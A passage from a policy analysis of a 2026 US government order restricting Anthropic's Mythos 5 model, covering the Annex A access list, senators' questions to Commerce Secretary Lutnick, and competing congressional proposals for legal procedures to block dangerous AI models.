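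He could also have offered an appeal without making the evidence public, since American courts have procedures for handling classified information. Officials working quickly from a list of 100 names will make mistakes, and a company confused with a Chinese supplier of almost the same name should have some way to point out the error.

Without criteria, outsiders can't tell a security judgment from a favor. If Lutnick approved one bank but not its main competitor, the first bank got a valuable tool for reasons the second couldn't learn or challenge. No public evidence suggests that Lutnick used the list to reward anyone, but an honest official should want a way to prove that he didn't.

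Maldonado criticizes the government and Anthropic for settling the dispute through private letters, which left no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Maldonado also fears that companies will share less about their models' weaknesses if they expect that sharing to lead to a recall.

Maldonado treats the limited return of Mythos 5 as proof that officials had narrower options all along, and thinks they should have tried something like it before a global shutdown. The signatories of the open letter were open to regulation, but wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluation with outside input, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and go no further than necessary. Annex A came 12 days after the letter. As far as the public can tell, it would not have met the first two conditions, but it restricted much less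 than the order it amended.

### The senators' questions

In an August 3 letter, U.S. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent Lutnick and five other senior officials the most detailed request for an explanation so far. They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as models become more capable. They complained that companies, customers and allies could not predict what the government would do.

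They asked nine questions, several of them about whether a company facing a restriction gets notice, whether it can submit technical evidence, how long a decision takes and how it can appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which was the main point of disagreement in June.

The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to informally request changes to a model while threatening export controls, and how the administration records such requests. The new classifier for Fable 5 fits that description quite well.

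The senators did not directly ask in any of their nine questions how Lutnick had chosen the organizations in Annex A. They did ask for the standards behind restrictions on "customer access", so a full answer might have explained his choices.

The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, by early September. The administration does not appear to have published one, though it may have replied privately. According to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the administration's unpublished testing framework, which the senators were still asking about, and sent edits in late July.

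### A legal power to block models

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to have more power over AI models. On June 10, two days before the order, he published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that the government should legally be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a framework published the same day, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay those that posed catastrophic risks. The framework listed four such risks, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (Quartz, 2026).

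Amodei could object to the June 12 order without contradicting himself, because he had asked for a legal process and instead got a letter on a Friday evening. But Anthropic can't consistently argue that the government should never stop a release. Its disagreement with Lutnick was about the evidence and the procedure.

Several proposals would create such a procedure. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes how the bill's emergency orders would work. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a draft under negotiation in the Senate. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic wrote and circulated in Congress. Rasser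 proposes an independent review agency.

| Proposal | What would justify a restriction | Who would decide | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days, and the company can get a hearing and go to court |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government, with details unsettled in September | The company can go to federal court |
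| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | No other agency could suspend a model |
| Rasser's agency | A security problem that independent experts have confirmed | The new agency | Emergency review within 72 hours and a written decision within 30 days |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order in June on a preliminary determination, and the 18 days of controls would have fitted within its 45-day limit. But he would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Unless the danger was too urgent to wait, he would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing, with the burden of proof on Lutnick.

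He would probably have struggled to meet that burden for the Amazon jailbreak. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A few minor, previously known flaws seem unlikely to qualify, though an unrestricted Mythos 5 in the hands of a hostile state might.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same thing would have led to an odd legal dispute. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model. GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so pointing to it would not have satisfied this exclusion. For help with cyber weapons, however, the bill also counts only assistance that "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could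 have argued that help from a model on general sale is publicly available.

The FRONTIER Act might not prevent another Annex A. It would let the Commerce Secretary "suspend or restrict" a model, which seems to include limiting it to named organizations, but Trahan's summary contains no rules for choosing them. The bill would be the only route for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason in June was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary might cite that reason and use an export-control letter again.

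Anthropic's draft would make a model harder to block, because Commerce would need to convince a judge first. That would have protected the company in June, but it could delay a block by hours when attackers were already using a model against hospitals. An order that takes effect immediately and expires soon seems a better compromise, since officials could act quickly but would have to justify extending it.

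Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft partly for this reason. They also objected that the outside evaluators it relies on would not need a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite part of the bill, but the change it described concerned which state laws the bill would override.

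The agency Rasser proposes would have a wider range of responses. It might require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and reserve controlled access for dangerous capabilities whose safeguards people can bypass. If it chose a list like Annex A, it would have to explain why in writing. Rasser wants the agency's leaders to have fixed terms, because the Commerce Secretary can currently dismiss the head of CAISI at will.

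Some proposals would require testing without giving the tester a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would make developers give the NSA access for testing but would not make them wait for the results. Neither proposal would have given Lutnick the power he used in June, but both would give officials better evidence before they used it.

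### What Congress has done

The most promising talks were in the Senate, between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

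Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had reportedly come close to a deal earlier, but put it on hold after disagreements with Anthropic, which opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* attributes this to sources who spoke to Punchbowl. If the sources are right, Anthropic helped delay a law broadly like the one Amodei had asked for in June, because it disliked how the government would use the power.

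Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. President Trump's continued opposition to regulation was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

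Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December. Any it has not passed when the session ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
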